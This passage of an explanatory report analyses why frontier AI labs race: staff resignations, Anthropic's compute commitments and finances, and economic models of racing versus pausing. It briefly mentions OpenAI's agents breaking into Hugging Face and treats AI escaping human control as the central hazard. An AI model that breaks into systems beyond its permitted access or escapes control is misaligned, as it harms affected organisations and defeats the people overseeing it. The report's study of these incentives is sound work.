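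The argument is plausible because it only requires rivals to want the same researchers, not to care about safety. There is also some evidence that Anthropic's reputation attracts people. Jacob Coxon, who trained models at OpenAI, moved to Anthropic in 2026 because of its work on safety, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, found in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic as the other way, though Anthropic was also growing quickly.

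The evidence that rivals then copy the practice is much weaker. It comes mainly from Amodei, who has an interest in the claim and doesn't name the practices in that passage. Rivals should also be most willing to copy practices that require little sacrifice, such as publishing a safety policy. A rival that could win ten researchers by delaying its next model for six months might well decide not to.

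Recruiting through a reputation for safety can also speed up AI. Coxon specialised in pretraining, the stage that gives a model most of its general abilities, so his move made Anthropic better able to build more powerful models. Amodei acknowledges a similar tension. He thinks a company has more influence over its rivals when it is ahead, but that staying ahead also speeds up the whole field.

### What resignations can achieve

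Coxon resigned in September 2026, after four months at Anthropic. He wrote that both of his former employers were "gambling with our lives", in a post that drew more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up his equity*. He left two months before any of his shares vested, so he had nothing to gain from exaggerating the power of Anthropic's models. He also said he hadn't seen the company compromise safety to beat competitors, but he objected that the pressure to race would eventually force it to.

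Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* reproduces Coxon's statement in Turkish. He wrote that many people at OpenAI hadn't really absorbed the danger, while staff at Anthropic understood it well but believed they had to get there first because nobody else would act responsibly. If he is right, hiring people who care about safety isn't enough to slow a company down. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI behave as intended, publicly agreed with Coxon and said the company had no plan yet.

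David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October, calling the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary.

In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (8 October 2026), Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist whose research helped make today's AI possible, asks employees who prioritize safety to quit. He argues that safety teams aren't slowing the race enough, and that their work sometimes comes second to releasing the next model. He accepts that there are "real reasons to continue", because insiders have information and resources that the public lacks. But he thinks that many have talked themselves into staying, as he once did. After Anthropic's stock market listing made many of its employees rich, he said again in CBS News' *"We're racing towards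 huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* that they should reconsider their work.

Bengio also offers researchers another place to work. LawZero, the non-profit he founded in 2025 to develop safer kinds of AI, received C$300 million from Canada and Germany in September, according to The Straits Times' *‘Godfather of AI’ says humanity is ‘losing control’ of the technology*. This means he competes for the same researchers, but it also makes his advice easier for them to follow.

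The main argument against quitting is that the lab will hire someone else, perhaps someone less careful. Suppose 300 of a lab's 1,000 researchers would object to releasing a dangerous model. If 200 of them leave, and only one in ten of their replacements would object, the lab still has 1,000 researchers and works as fast as before, but the number who would object falls to 120.

Some employees are harder for a lab to replace than others. It can probably find another junior engineer within weeks, but companies wouldn't offer $100 million for researchers who were easy to replace. Employees do more damage by leaving together than by leaving one at a time, as the revolt at OpenAI showed. Threatening to leave can work even better than leaving, since the company can keep its staff by meeting their demands.

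Someone who quits can still affect the race without slowing the lab directly. Coxon gave the public and politicians an insider's warning, which is harder to dismiss than a campaigner's. Its effect is hard to judge because OpenAI's agents had recently broken into Hugging Face and Amodei was already calling for the industry to slow down. Resignations can also backfire. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety, and their company is now one of the main competitors.

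### If AI does the research

Researchers have this power only as long as labs need them. As AI takes over more of the work, the value of the people who remain may rise before it falls. If AI did part of a research project in no time, and people took as long as before over the rest, then

speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − share of the work done by AI)

If AI automated half the work, the same staff would finish twice as fast, and if it automated 90%, they would finish ten times as fast. Each person's remaining work would then affect far more research, so losing an expert who chooses the right experiments could set a lab back more than it does today. Junior staff might lose their bargaining power much sooner, because AI can already do many of their tasks.

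MiniMax's figure of 80% of new code written by AI would imply a fivefold speed-up only if writing code were the whole job. Researchers also have to check results and wait for experiments to run, so the real gain is smaller. Because experiments need compute, automating more of the labour would make compute the tighter limit, which would favour American companies over Chinese ones.

If AI could do all of a lab's research, the lab could lose most of its scientists and barely slow down. Employees could still warn the public, but they could no longer slow the work by refusing to do it. Researchers who want to set conditions on how their employers build AI therefore have a reason to act before AI can replace them.

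## Why do AI companies find it costly to slow down?

A frontier lab has to order compute long before it knows how much revenue that compute will bring in. Anthropic usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026). If a lab then slows down, it still has to pay for the capacity it booked, while its rivals release newer models and compete for its customers.

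Most of the detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, which had to publish its accounts before it listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. OpenAI has filed its paperwork confidentially and doesn't plan to list until 2027, so outsiders know much less about its contracts.

### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Rijo reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026) that Anthropic's revenue reached $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $11.6 billion in the second quarter and $1.4 billion a year earlier, but that it still made an operating loss of $567 million. Customers wanted more than its existing chips could supply, so it rented $5 billion of extra compute at short notice and at much higher prices. It also took a $2 billion accounting charge for a donation-matching programme.

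Anthropic's future bills are far larger. By 10 November, it had signed purchases and leases worth $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). These commitments run until 2045 and are mostly for compute. About $70.7 billion falls due within 12 months and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. That averages $106 billion a year, while Anthropic takes in about $68 billion a year at its third-quarter pace. It can meet these commitments only if it keeps growing or keeps raising money.

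Anthropic can cancel a large deal with SpaceX from 2027 with 90 days' notice, according to Muppidi and Hirsch in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business*. But it seems unable to get out of most of its spending commitments. Reuters saw an earlier draft of Anthropic's prospectus that listed at least $518 billion of spending, and reported that about 80% of it either couldn't be cancelled or had to be paid whether or not Anthropic used the chips (IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026)). Many of Anthropic's customers, by contrast, can cut their spending at any time, and five customers provide about a quarter of its revenue.

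The suppliers also depend on growth. Nvidia took in $115.8 billion in one quarter, twice as much as a year earlier, Xinhua reported on 17 November. When Anthropic listed, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft and TSMC together bought $26 billion of its shares, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). If Anthropic slowed down and ordered fewer chips, these companies could lose sales and their shares in Anthropic could fall.

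### Why a lead doesn't pay for long

More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. AI labs therefore have to keep replacing their best products. None of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has held the lead for long, and Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models are only about four months behind the best closed ones.

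Customers seem willing to pay much more for a better model, but a lab can charge that premium only while its model is better. Moonshot sells its Kimi K3.1 Pro at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic cut its Opus prices by 20% in September 2026, after OpenAI made a fivefold cut in July. On Vercel, a platform for software developers, open models handled over half of all text traffic in August, up from 13% in April, but Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the money spent there.

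Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, it falls about 3.6-fold in six months. If a lab finishes a model that can do a task for $1 and holds it back for six months, customers may be able to get the same work done elsewhere for 28 cents by the time it comes out. The lab would lose less if no rival had matched the model by then.

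Prices for processing text have fallen more slowly, by 97% between the end of 2024 and October 2026, or roughly sevenfold a year, according to Morningstar. Malik Ahmed Khan, an analyst at Morningstar, said that even a 90% price cut wouldn't reduce total spending if use kept growing at its current pace. But falling prices mean that a lab can't rely for long on income from a model it has already built.

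Chips lose value too, and lenders have started to ask for protection. In October 2026, three banks and the investment firm Blackstone agreed to finance a new company that will buy $63 billion of Broadcom equipment and lease it to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying and the equipment sells for less than 72.5% of the outstanding debt, Broadcom pays the gap between the sale price and that 72.5%, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026). For example, if $40 billion of debt were outstanding and the equipment sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would owe $9 billion.

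### What a six-month delay would cost

Suppose Anthropic released no new models for the six months after September 2026 while its rivals kept releasing them. If its revenue stayed at $17 billion a quarter, it would take in $34 billion. If revenue would otherwise have grown by 20% a quarter, the delay would cost it $11 billion in revenue. At the third quarter's growth rate of 47%, it would cost $27 billion.

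Those figures assume every existing customer stays. By the end of the delay, all of Anthropic's models would be at least six months old, and models of that age currently bring in less than a fifth of its revenue. If 25% of the revenue from its newer models went to competitors, Anthropic would lose another $3.4 billion each quarter. Meanwhile, it would owe around $35 billion on its contracts, assuming the payments are spread evenly over the year.

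Lower revenue could also make Anthropic's debts more expensive. Anthropic can cover some of its lease payments by giving Broadcom up to $42 billion of convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. The interest rate is 9%, but it rises to 13% if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, which would add $1.7 billion a year in interest on the full amount. Broadcom could then also take shares at 15% below the market price, which would leave existing shareholders with a smaller part of the company.

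Anthropic could survive this. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and its listing raised about $79 billion more, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. With the $26 billion from suppliers, this money would cover the next year's contracts more than three times over.

A pause in training might raise Anthropic's income at first. In the first half of 2026, the company spent $8.9 billion on compute. Less than a third of that went to serving customers, and most of the rest went to training, research and its own use of Claude, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Anthropic kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying for the compute used to serve customers. Since demand exceeded supply, it could have used some of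 its research chips to sell more access to its existing models.

The main cost of pausing comes later, when customers leave for a better product. If every lab paused at once, customers would have nothing newer to switch to, and labs would avoid much of that cost. They would still owe payments under their contracts, and their growth might still slow, but no lab would lose its place to another.

### What investors have paid for

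Investors valued Anthropic at around $2 trillion on its first day of trading, nearly 30 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. That price makes sense only if they expect the company to grow much larger. In *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, David Hsu of the Wharton business school told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race while admitting that AI's abilities could outpace safety.

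Ordinary shareholders can't vote to make Anthropic go faster. Its seven co-founders control 50.1% of the vote, and a separate trust elects four of the seven directors. On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei said that Anthropic would take as long as it needed to make its models safe and that it "will not bend to either business or political pressure". He argued that the new money made this easier.

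Investors can put pressure on a company without outvoting its founders. They can sell its shares or refuse to lend it more, and a lower share price makes it harder to recruit staff. Investors had already grown uneasy about spending on AI before Anthropic's listing, and the company has to compete for capital with other large borrowers and sellers of shares. Meta alone wants to raise up to $95 billion, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026).

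Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that its safety measures could slow it down compared with less careful competitors. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the same document that Anthropic wouldn't slow down unless the whole industry did. But Amodei later announced, on 30 November, that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

OpenAI's Sam Altman said in September that safety worries made this an "ill-advised moment to go public". But Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?* points out that OpenAI hadn't expected to be ready until 2027 anyway.

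### A model of the race

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, estimates how much faster competing labs develop AI than they would under a single limit on development speed that binds them all. Gan models three labs during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate the engineering of new AI models and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

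At full speed, each lab uses 50% of its compute for research that makes models more capable, 5% for safety research and 45% for serving customers, and takeoff lasts 18 months. Progress speeds up because better models help with the research. The labs make the first half of the progress in about 15 months and the second half in three.

The danger is that AI escapes human control or causes some other catastrophe. Gan describes it as a hazard, the rate at which a catastrophe is expected to occur, given that it hasn't happened yet. Half of it comes from having a powerful model in use, and half from training a stronger one whose properties nobody knows. Monthly hazards add up over the takeoff period, and

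probability of catastrophe = 1 − e^(−total hazard)

so a total hazard of 1.39 gives a probability of 75%, the figure that Gan uses for takeoff at full speed.

A year of safety research, at 5% of compute, cuts the hazard of every later model to about 36% of what it would have been at the same level of capability. Slowing down gives this research more time to work, but it also means living longer with each dangerous model. If safety research achieved nothing, delay would only add danger, and even a common rule wouldn't slow the labs.

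One lab eventually wins commercial leadership, a prize worth three times what each company is worth without it. Arriving early helps but doesn't guarantee victory. A lab that is a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals wins with a probability of 55%, compared with a third if all three are level. Each lab chooses its research share to get the highest

expected payoff = chance of no catastrophe × discount for waiting × (value of company + prize × chance of winning)

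A catastrophe destroys all three companies, whichever lab causes it.

### Why cutting research buys little time

It might seem that a lab could double the length of takeoff by halving its research. Gan's equation for the arrival date shows why it can't. With the model's standard numbers, if x is the percentage of compute that goes to research and T is the number of months until takeoff ends, then

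2^(T/12) = 1 + √(50/x) × (2^(18/12) − 1)

If x falls from 50 to 25, the square root is 1.414 and the bracket is 1.828. The right-hand side is then 3.586, and T is 12 × log₂(3.586), or 22.1 months, so cutting research in half delays arrival by only about four months.

Part of the reason is that research has diminishing returns. A lab needs four times the compute to go twice as fast, so half the compute still gives it 71% of the speed. That alone would stretch 18 months to about 25. The actual delay is shorter because the lab's stock of chips keeps growing. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, so a lab that takes longer does its later research with far more compute. To delay arrival by a whole year, the labs would have to cut the share of compute they use for research to 7.7%.

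### The hazard externality

Whether a lab slows down depends on what one more month is worth to it. If it waits a month alone, its expected payoff falls by 2.75%. Of that, 2.5% comes from a lower chance of winning the prize and 0.25% from discounting, because money that arrives later is worth less. If all three labs wait together, their chances of winning don't change, so each loses only the 0.25%.

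The benefit of waiting also depends on how many labs wait. Each of the three labs produces a third of the hazard, so a delay by one lab reduces the total by only a third as much as a delay by all three. A lab will wait alone only if a month's delay lowers the total hazard by at least 2.75%. The same delay by all three would therefore have to lower it by at least 3 × 2.75%, or about 8.3%, before any lab chose to wait alone. Under a common rule, a reduction of 0.25% is enough to make waiting worthwhile.

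Gan calls part of this gap the hazard externality. A lab that speeds up puts all three companies at risk but considers only its own possible loss. The rest comes from competition for the prize. Even the common rule in the model leaves out most of the harm a catastrophe would do, because it protects only the labs' own future profits. A government that also counted everyone else's lives would have reason to set a stricter limit.

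The gap produces very different speeds:

| | Compute used for research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule that allows at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Race without the contest for the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Race without the hazard externality | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
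| One lab adopts the common rule's share alone | 0.06% (rivals: 35%) | 69 months (rivals: 20) | 57% |

The 37 months and the rivals' 20 months follow from Gan's equation.

The 69-month delay requires something close to a ban on capability research. It also depends on the labs continuing to double their compute every six months, which would leave them with about 2,900 times as much as they started with. Labs that had nearly stopped training new models might struggle to get investors to pay for that. The one-year delay is easier to imagine, and in the model it still cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 47%.

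### Why one lab can't do much alone

If one lab adopts the common rule's research share and the other two don't have to, the probability of catastrophe falls to 57%, which is 27% of the improvement the common rule would bring. The other two labs slow down somewhat, from 50% to 35%, but still produce most of the danger.

By Gan's formulas, a lab that holds back alone also lowers its own expected payoff by about a fifth. Its chance of avoiding a catastrophe rises from 25% to 43%, but its chance of winning the prize falls from a third to about 1%. Each rival's payoff more than doubles, because the rivals get the same extra safety and have one fewer competitor. Under the common rule, all three labs would more than triple their payoffs. A lab can therefore, without contradicting itself, ask for regulation and keep racing until the regulation comes.

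A voluntary promise by all three labs to slow down wouldn't hold in the model either, because once they had all done so, each could improve its own prospects by speeding up again.

### What audits can change

Audits and safety controls can make AI development safer without making it slower. Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 that asks companies for both but sets no limit on speed. If the audits led every lab to spend 25% of its compute on safety, the modeled probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. But the labs would also raise the share they spend on research from 50% to 75%, leaving nothing for customers. With the same safety spending under a common rule, the probability would be 4.1%.

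Audits might instead make safety research more productive. If the labs learned 25% more from each month of research and kept the same pace, the probability of catastrophe would fall to 63%. In the model, they use some of the extra safety to go faster, so the probability falls only to 66%. Neither change makes arriving first less valuable, so the labs have as much reason to race as before.

Gan finds one other way to remove that reason. If every lab immediately published all its findings about capability, research by one would advance them all, and none could get ahead. They would then choose the same pace as under the common rule. Actual open releases are far from this, because labs publish late and keep much of their work private. The model also leaves out competitors abroad, who would see the published findings too.

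### How far to trust the numbers

The model's results depend on its assumptions, many of which are guesses. The 18 months, the three labs and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing labs put half their compute into research, then calculates how strongly the prize must reward speed to make them do so. The importance of the prize in the model is therefore partly a result of that assumption.

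With some inputs, the labs don't choose 50% at any level of competition. This happens, for example, when takeoff is shorter than about 13 months. The same danger is then concentrated in less time, so moving through it quickly avoids more exposure, and a lab does better by either nearly stopping or racing at full speed. This is a serious limitation, because the AI Futures Project's median forecasts of takeoff length range from 9 to 18 months.

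The fit also fails if the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, because discounting and the hazard externality are then enough to push labs past 50% without any prize. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5–10%, though these don't assume a takeoff at full speed. Labs could still race where the fit fails. If the strength of the contest stays fixed and takeoff shortens to a year, labs in Gan's model put 95% of their compute into research.

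The model also leaves out revenue from customers during takeoff, so it omits both the sales that a pause makes possible and the customers that a pause later drives away. Each lab in the model chooses one research share and keeps it throughout. But real labs can watch each other and respond, as labs do in a model by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh.

Which of the two forces matters more depends on which is removed first. Removing the contest first cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, and then removing the hazard externality cuts it to 6%. By that count, the contest explains 91% of the difference between racing and the common rule. Removing the externality first cuts the probability from 75% to 33%, which leaves the contest to explain only 39% of the difference. The order matters because the forces multiply each other. A racing lab counts only a third of the harm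 to the industry, so any reward for speed weighs three times as much against that harm.

The contest explains 65% of the difference, averaged over both orders. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, that share falls to 44%. A common rule would then lower the probability from 25% to about 4%, a reduction of 21 percentage points rather than 69.

*The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025) argues that the race will stop only when companies themselves bear the losses from ruin, and proposes making them liable for it. In Gan's model, a lab that had to count all the harm its own research might do to the industry would slow down a great deal, even with the prize for winning still available. But liability is a weak deterrent against the worst outcomes, because a company can't pay more than it owns and a catastrophe may leave it with nothing.

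### Does the number of labs matter?

More competitors can make the AI race more dangerous. In Gan's model, two labs put 11% of their compute into research, three put in 50%, and four or five put in 95%. The probability of catastrophe rises from 53% to 75% and then 81%. An additional lab gives each of the others one more rival to beat, and it means that each lab takes a smaller share of the total harm into account.

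That calculation assumes that, for a given research share, the industry's total hazard is the same however many labs there are. If each new lab instead adds its own hazard, individual labs may race less hard as the number of labs grows, but total risk still rises in the cases Gan tests, which range from one to five labs.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race in which firms share a fixed amount of resources, and whatever they spend on speed they can't spend on safety. In the model, splitting the same resources among more firms shifts spending towards speed. Beyond a certain number of firms, they keep racing even when they expect the result to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in a UChicago Harris article (2026) that a firm would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well try to win.

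The two models differ more on what one careful company can achieve. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors find that if a firm can convincingly commit to slowing down, its rivals should slow down too, which can leave everyone better off. In Gan's model, the rivals' response depends on the size of the prize. With the standard numbers, a small slowdown by one lab has almost no effect on its rivals, and a large one slows them only partly. Both results require rivals to believe that the lab will slow down as promised, which is difficult when nobody outside a lab can see how it uses its chips.

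Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but makes it safer when there are few firms and more dangerous when there are many. Limiting access to compute could therefore make AGI more dangerous when there are only a few labs, because they might cut safety work to keep up their speed. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. That would give a few companies even more power over the technology, and merging American labs wouldn't reduce the number in China.

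*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that firms are more likely to release AI too early when their technologies are similar. It also shows that competition can slow a firm down, because the firm may wait for its rivals to take the risk of trying a new technology first. But frontier labs use similar methods and learn quickly from each other's models, so a lab that waits to see what goes wrong at its rivals may lose customers to them.

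## When can rivals hold back without an agreement?

In Gan's model, labs that all promised to slow down would each gain by breaking the promise. In some other models, rivals hold back out of self-interest under certain conditions, without a treaty or regulator forcing them to. Whether they do depends largely on how dangerous each side thinks the race is and whether it expects the other to hold back too.

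### Two simple games

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, models two rivals who each choose once between racing to build superintelligence and holding back. If neither races, nothing changes. If one races, it wins unless its AI causes a catastrophe, which ruins both. If both race, each has an even chance of finishing first, and the risk of catastrophe is the same as when only one races.

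Let winning be worth 10, losing −10 and a catastrophe −100. If both rivals believe that a race has a 5% chance of ending in catastrophe, one that races alone can expect 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100, or 4.5. In each cell of this table, A's payoff comes first:

| 5% chance of catastrophe | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0, 0 | −14.5, 4.5 |
| A races | 4.5, −14.5 | −5, −5 |

A does better by racing, whatever B does. It gets 4.5 instead of 0 if B holds back, and −5 instead of −14.5 if B races. B is in the same position, so both race and get −5, although each would get 0 if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. In this situation, neither can rely on the other's promise to hold back unless someone can punish whoever breaks it.

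Now suppose both believe the chance of catastrophe is 20%, and nothing else changes:

| 20% chance of catastrophe | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0, 0 | −28, −12 |
| A races | −12, −28 | −20, −20 |

A still prefers to race if B races, since −20 is better than −28. But if B holds back, A prefers to hold back too, because 0 is better than −12. This is an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt. It has two equilibria, one where both sides hold back and one where both race. In each, neither side can do better by changing only its own choice.

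Both sides prefer the outcome where both hold back, so nobody has to force them into it, but each needs enough confidence that the other will hold back too. With these numbers, A should hold back if it thinks there is at least a 40% chance that B will. If the chance of catastrophe were 10%, A would need to be 90% sure that B will hold back.

The game changes from one kind to the other at the point where racing alone stops paying:

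chance of catastrophe = value of winning ÷ (value of winning + cost of catastrophe)

Here that is 10 ÷ 110, or about 9%. If a catastrophe were 99 times as bad as winning is good, 1% would be enough. The formula leaves out the harm from losing, because nobody loses to a rival that holds back. But that harm does affect how much trust the rivals need. If it were 50 instead of 10 in the second table, A would have to be 67% sure that B would hold back, not 40%.

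According to the LessWrong post, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% or more, which would place them in the assurance game at these payoffs. A reader objected that some leaders may value winning much more highly. Someone who expects superintelligence to save them from ageing and death could see winning as about as good as a catastrophe would be bad, which would raise the threshold to 50%.

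The bad equilibrium remains in this game even if the catastrophe would be enormous because, as in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, a player whose rival will race anyway may as well try to win. In Tan's model of the "suicide region", from *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), players also race however large the shared loss is. The result depends on a second racer adding no danger. If the loser's AI could also cause a catastrophe, A would make the world safer by staying out, and would do so whatever B did if the risk were high enough.

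Researchers disagree about which game-theory model fits the race between governments. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) observes that the usual case for racing treats it as a prisoner's dilemma. The paper responds that supporters of racing may overestimate the benefits of winning, and that racing makes the opponent more likely to race. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that states face a "trust dilemma", also called an assurance game. It argues that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, then a race to build it also risks a war between great powers and a loss of control. Only governments that believe in those risks would have this reason to hold back.

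### The first formal model

A lab can do slightly less safety work instead of either racing at full speed or stopping. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presented the first formal model of this choice.

In the model, each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, which is capability minus safety level, builds the first powerful AI. The probability of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety level. If the maximum capability is high, capability affects who wins more than reducing safety does.

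A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 1 minus its "enmity" if another team wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The model's most surprising result is about information. These are the probabilities of disaster for two teams with a maximum capability of 1.5:

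| What each team knows | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 25% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 50% | 33% |
| Everyone's capability | 52% | 30% |

Teams that know nothing all choose the same safety level, which is 0.75 when enmity is 1. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to cut corners, because it can't win otherwise. At the same enmity, it sets its safety level at half its capability, so a team with a capability of 0.5 accepts a 75% chance of disaster if it wins. If both teams are weak, the winner will therefore have a low safety level.

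If everyone knows everyone's capability, the stronger team always wins, but it is only as careful as its lead allows. With an enmity of 1, a team that is 0.2 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.2, because if it were any more cautious, the other team could find it worthwhile to overtake it. A close race is therefore very dangerous once both sides know it is close.

Lower enmity makes the race safer in every row. More teams usually make it more dangerous. With five teams that know nothing and an enmity of 1, the probability of disaster rises from 25% to 70%.

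These probabilities are high partly because the model assumes that, at full enmity, a team considers a disaster no worse than a rival's victory. A team that feared extinction more than defeat would take more care. Each team also chooses its safety level only once, so it can't reward a careful rival or retaliate against a reckless one.

### A race in which rivals can respond

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two rival firms that can watch each other and change speed at any time. Each firm chooses a speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing at full speed), and its capability is the sum of its progress so far.

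Safety, which represents alignment research and society's preparations, advances at its own fixed speed between 0 and 1. It sets a threshold, the level of capability that people can handle safely. There is no danger while neither firm is above the threshold. Once the leading firm passes it, both firms face a hazard, which may grow as the leader gets further above it. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Pausing above the threshold doesn't end the danger immediately, because the leader's model remains too powerful until safety catches up.

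Before any disaster, a firm's profit depends on both capabilities:

profit = e^(α × own capability − β × rival's capability)

The first parameter, α, is larger than β, so both firms earn more when they advance together.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two ways of playing this game. In the "racing profile", both firms go at full speed whatever happens. In the "pacing profile", a firm that is behind races to catch up, and the leader decides whether and when to wait for it. Once the firms are level at the threshold, they stay there, advancing only as fast as safety does. If they are level but slightly above the threshold, they pause. If they are far above it, they race, because waiting for safety to catch up would take too long.

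### A worked example

Take α = 0.3, β = 0.2, a safety speed of 0.5 and a discount rate of 0.15, and treat one unit of time as a year. Suppose the hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold, and that the firms start level, exactly on it. As a multiple of a firm's current yearly profit, its future is then worth

joint pacing = 1 ÷ (0.15 − 0.5 × (0.3 − 0.2)) = 10

joint racing = 1 ÷ (0.15 − (0.3 − 0.2) + hazard) = 1 ÷ (0.05 + hazard)

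Joint pacing is worth at least as much as joint racing once the hazard reaches 0.05, or about a 5% chance of disaster per year. At a hazard of 0.10, joint racing is worth only 6.7.

But 0.05 isn't the point at which racing stops being an equilibrium. A firm might agree that pacing together would be better and still race, because it expects its rival to race regardless. Fudenberg and Koh's main theorem therefore has two cutoffs:

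lower cutoff = (1 − safety speed) × (α − β) = 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05

upper cutoff = (1 − safety speed) × α = 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15

Both follow from what a firm gains by advancing capability faster than safety. Racing adds half a unit of capability a year compared with pacing. If both firms race, the rival's progress cancels much of the benefit, and each firm's profits grow only 0.05 a year faster, which isn't worth a hazard above 0.05.

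If a rival will race regardless, the rival's progress hurts the leader either way, so the leader considers only its own gain from racing. Racing gives it an extra half unit of progress, which adds 0.15 a year to its profit growth. It keeps racing unless the hazard is higher than that. Above 0.15, a leader on the threshold gains by slowing down at least briefly, so racing whatever happens is no longer an equilibrium.

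| Hazard per year | Value of joint racing (joint pacing is worth 10) | Which profiles are equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 12.5 | Racing only |
| 0.06 | 9.1 | Racing and pacing |
| 0.10 | 6.7 | Racing and pacing |
| 0.20 | 4.0 | Pacing only |

The middle region is a version of the assurance game. Both firms would rather pace, but whether they do depends on what each expects of the other, so a public commitment by one firm could matter a great deal. Below 0.05, a commitment would achieve nothing because each firm would rather race.

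Faster safety research makes restraint easier. If safety advanced at a speed of 0.8, the cutoffs would fall to 0.02 and 0.06, because a firm would gain much less by racing. Patience also makes restraint easier when the hazard grows with distance above the threshold, because an impatient firm gives less weight to dangers that come late in a race.

Whether firms pause also depends on where they start. With a hazard of 0.10, the formulas imply that firms that are level with each other pause only if they are less than about 1.6 years of full-speed progress above the threshold. If they let safety fall further behind, they keep racing, even though they would have paused earlier.

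A large lead can make restraint less likely too. At the same hazard, a leader on the threshold waits for its rival only if its lead is less than about 2.7 years of full-speed progress. With a larger lead, it would lose too much profit by letting the rival catch up. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, a larger lead always makes the winner more careful when everyone's capability is known. The models differ because Armstrong and colleagues' leader gives up only as much of its lead as it needs to win safely, while Fudenberg and Koh's leader eventually loses its lead altogether if it paces.

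### Hidden progress

AI companies use models internally before releasing them, so a company may not know how far its rival has got. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed delay between building a model and deploying it. In this version, only deployed models earn profits or create danger, and each firm sees its rival's progress only when the rival deploys.

A firm can now race in secret until it releases its first faster model, and by then its rival can't remove its lead by racing too. Joint pacing lasts only if the threat of a later race outweighs the gain from that lead. In the worked example, at a hazard of 0.10, it does if the secrecy lasts no more than about 5.8 years, far longer than any AI company keeps a model to itself. The limit falls to one year at a hazard of 0.06 and about five weeks at 0.051. Secrecy therefore undermines joint pacing most when the firms only slightly prefer pacing to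 racing.

Above the upper cutoff, joint pacing is possible however long the delay, but in this version joint racing is also possible at every level of hazard. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from letting an outside evaluator, such as the AI-testing non-profit METR, report on their internal progress.

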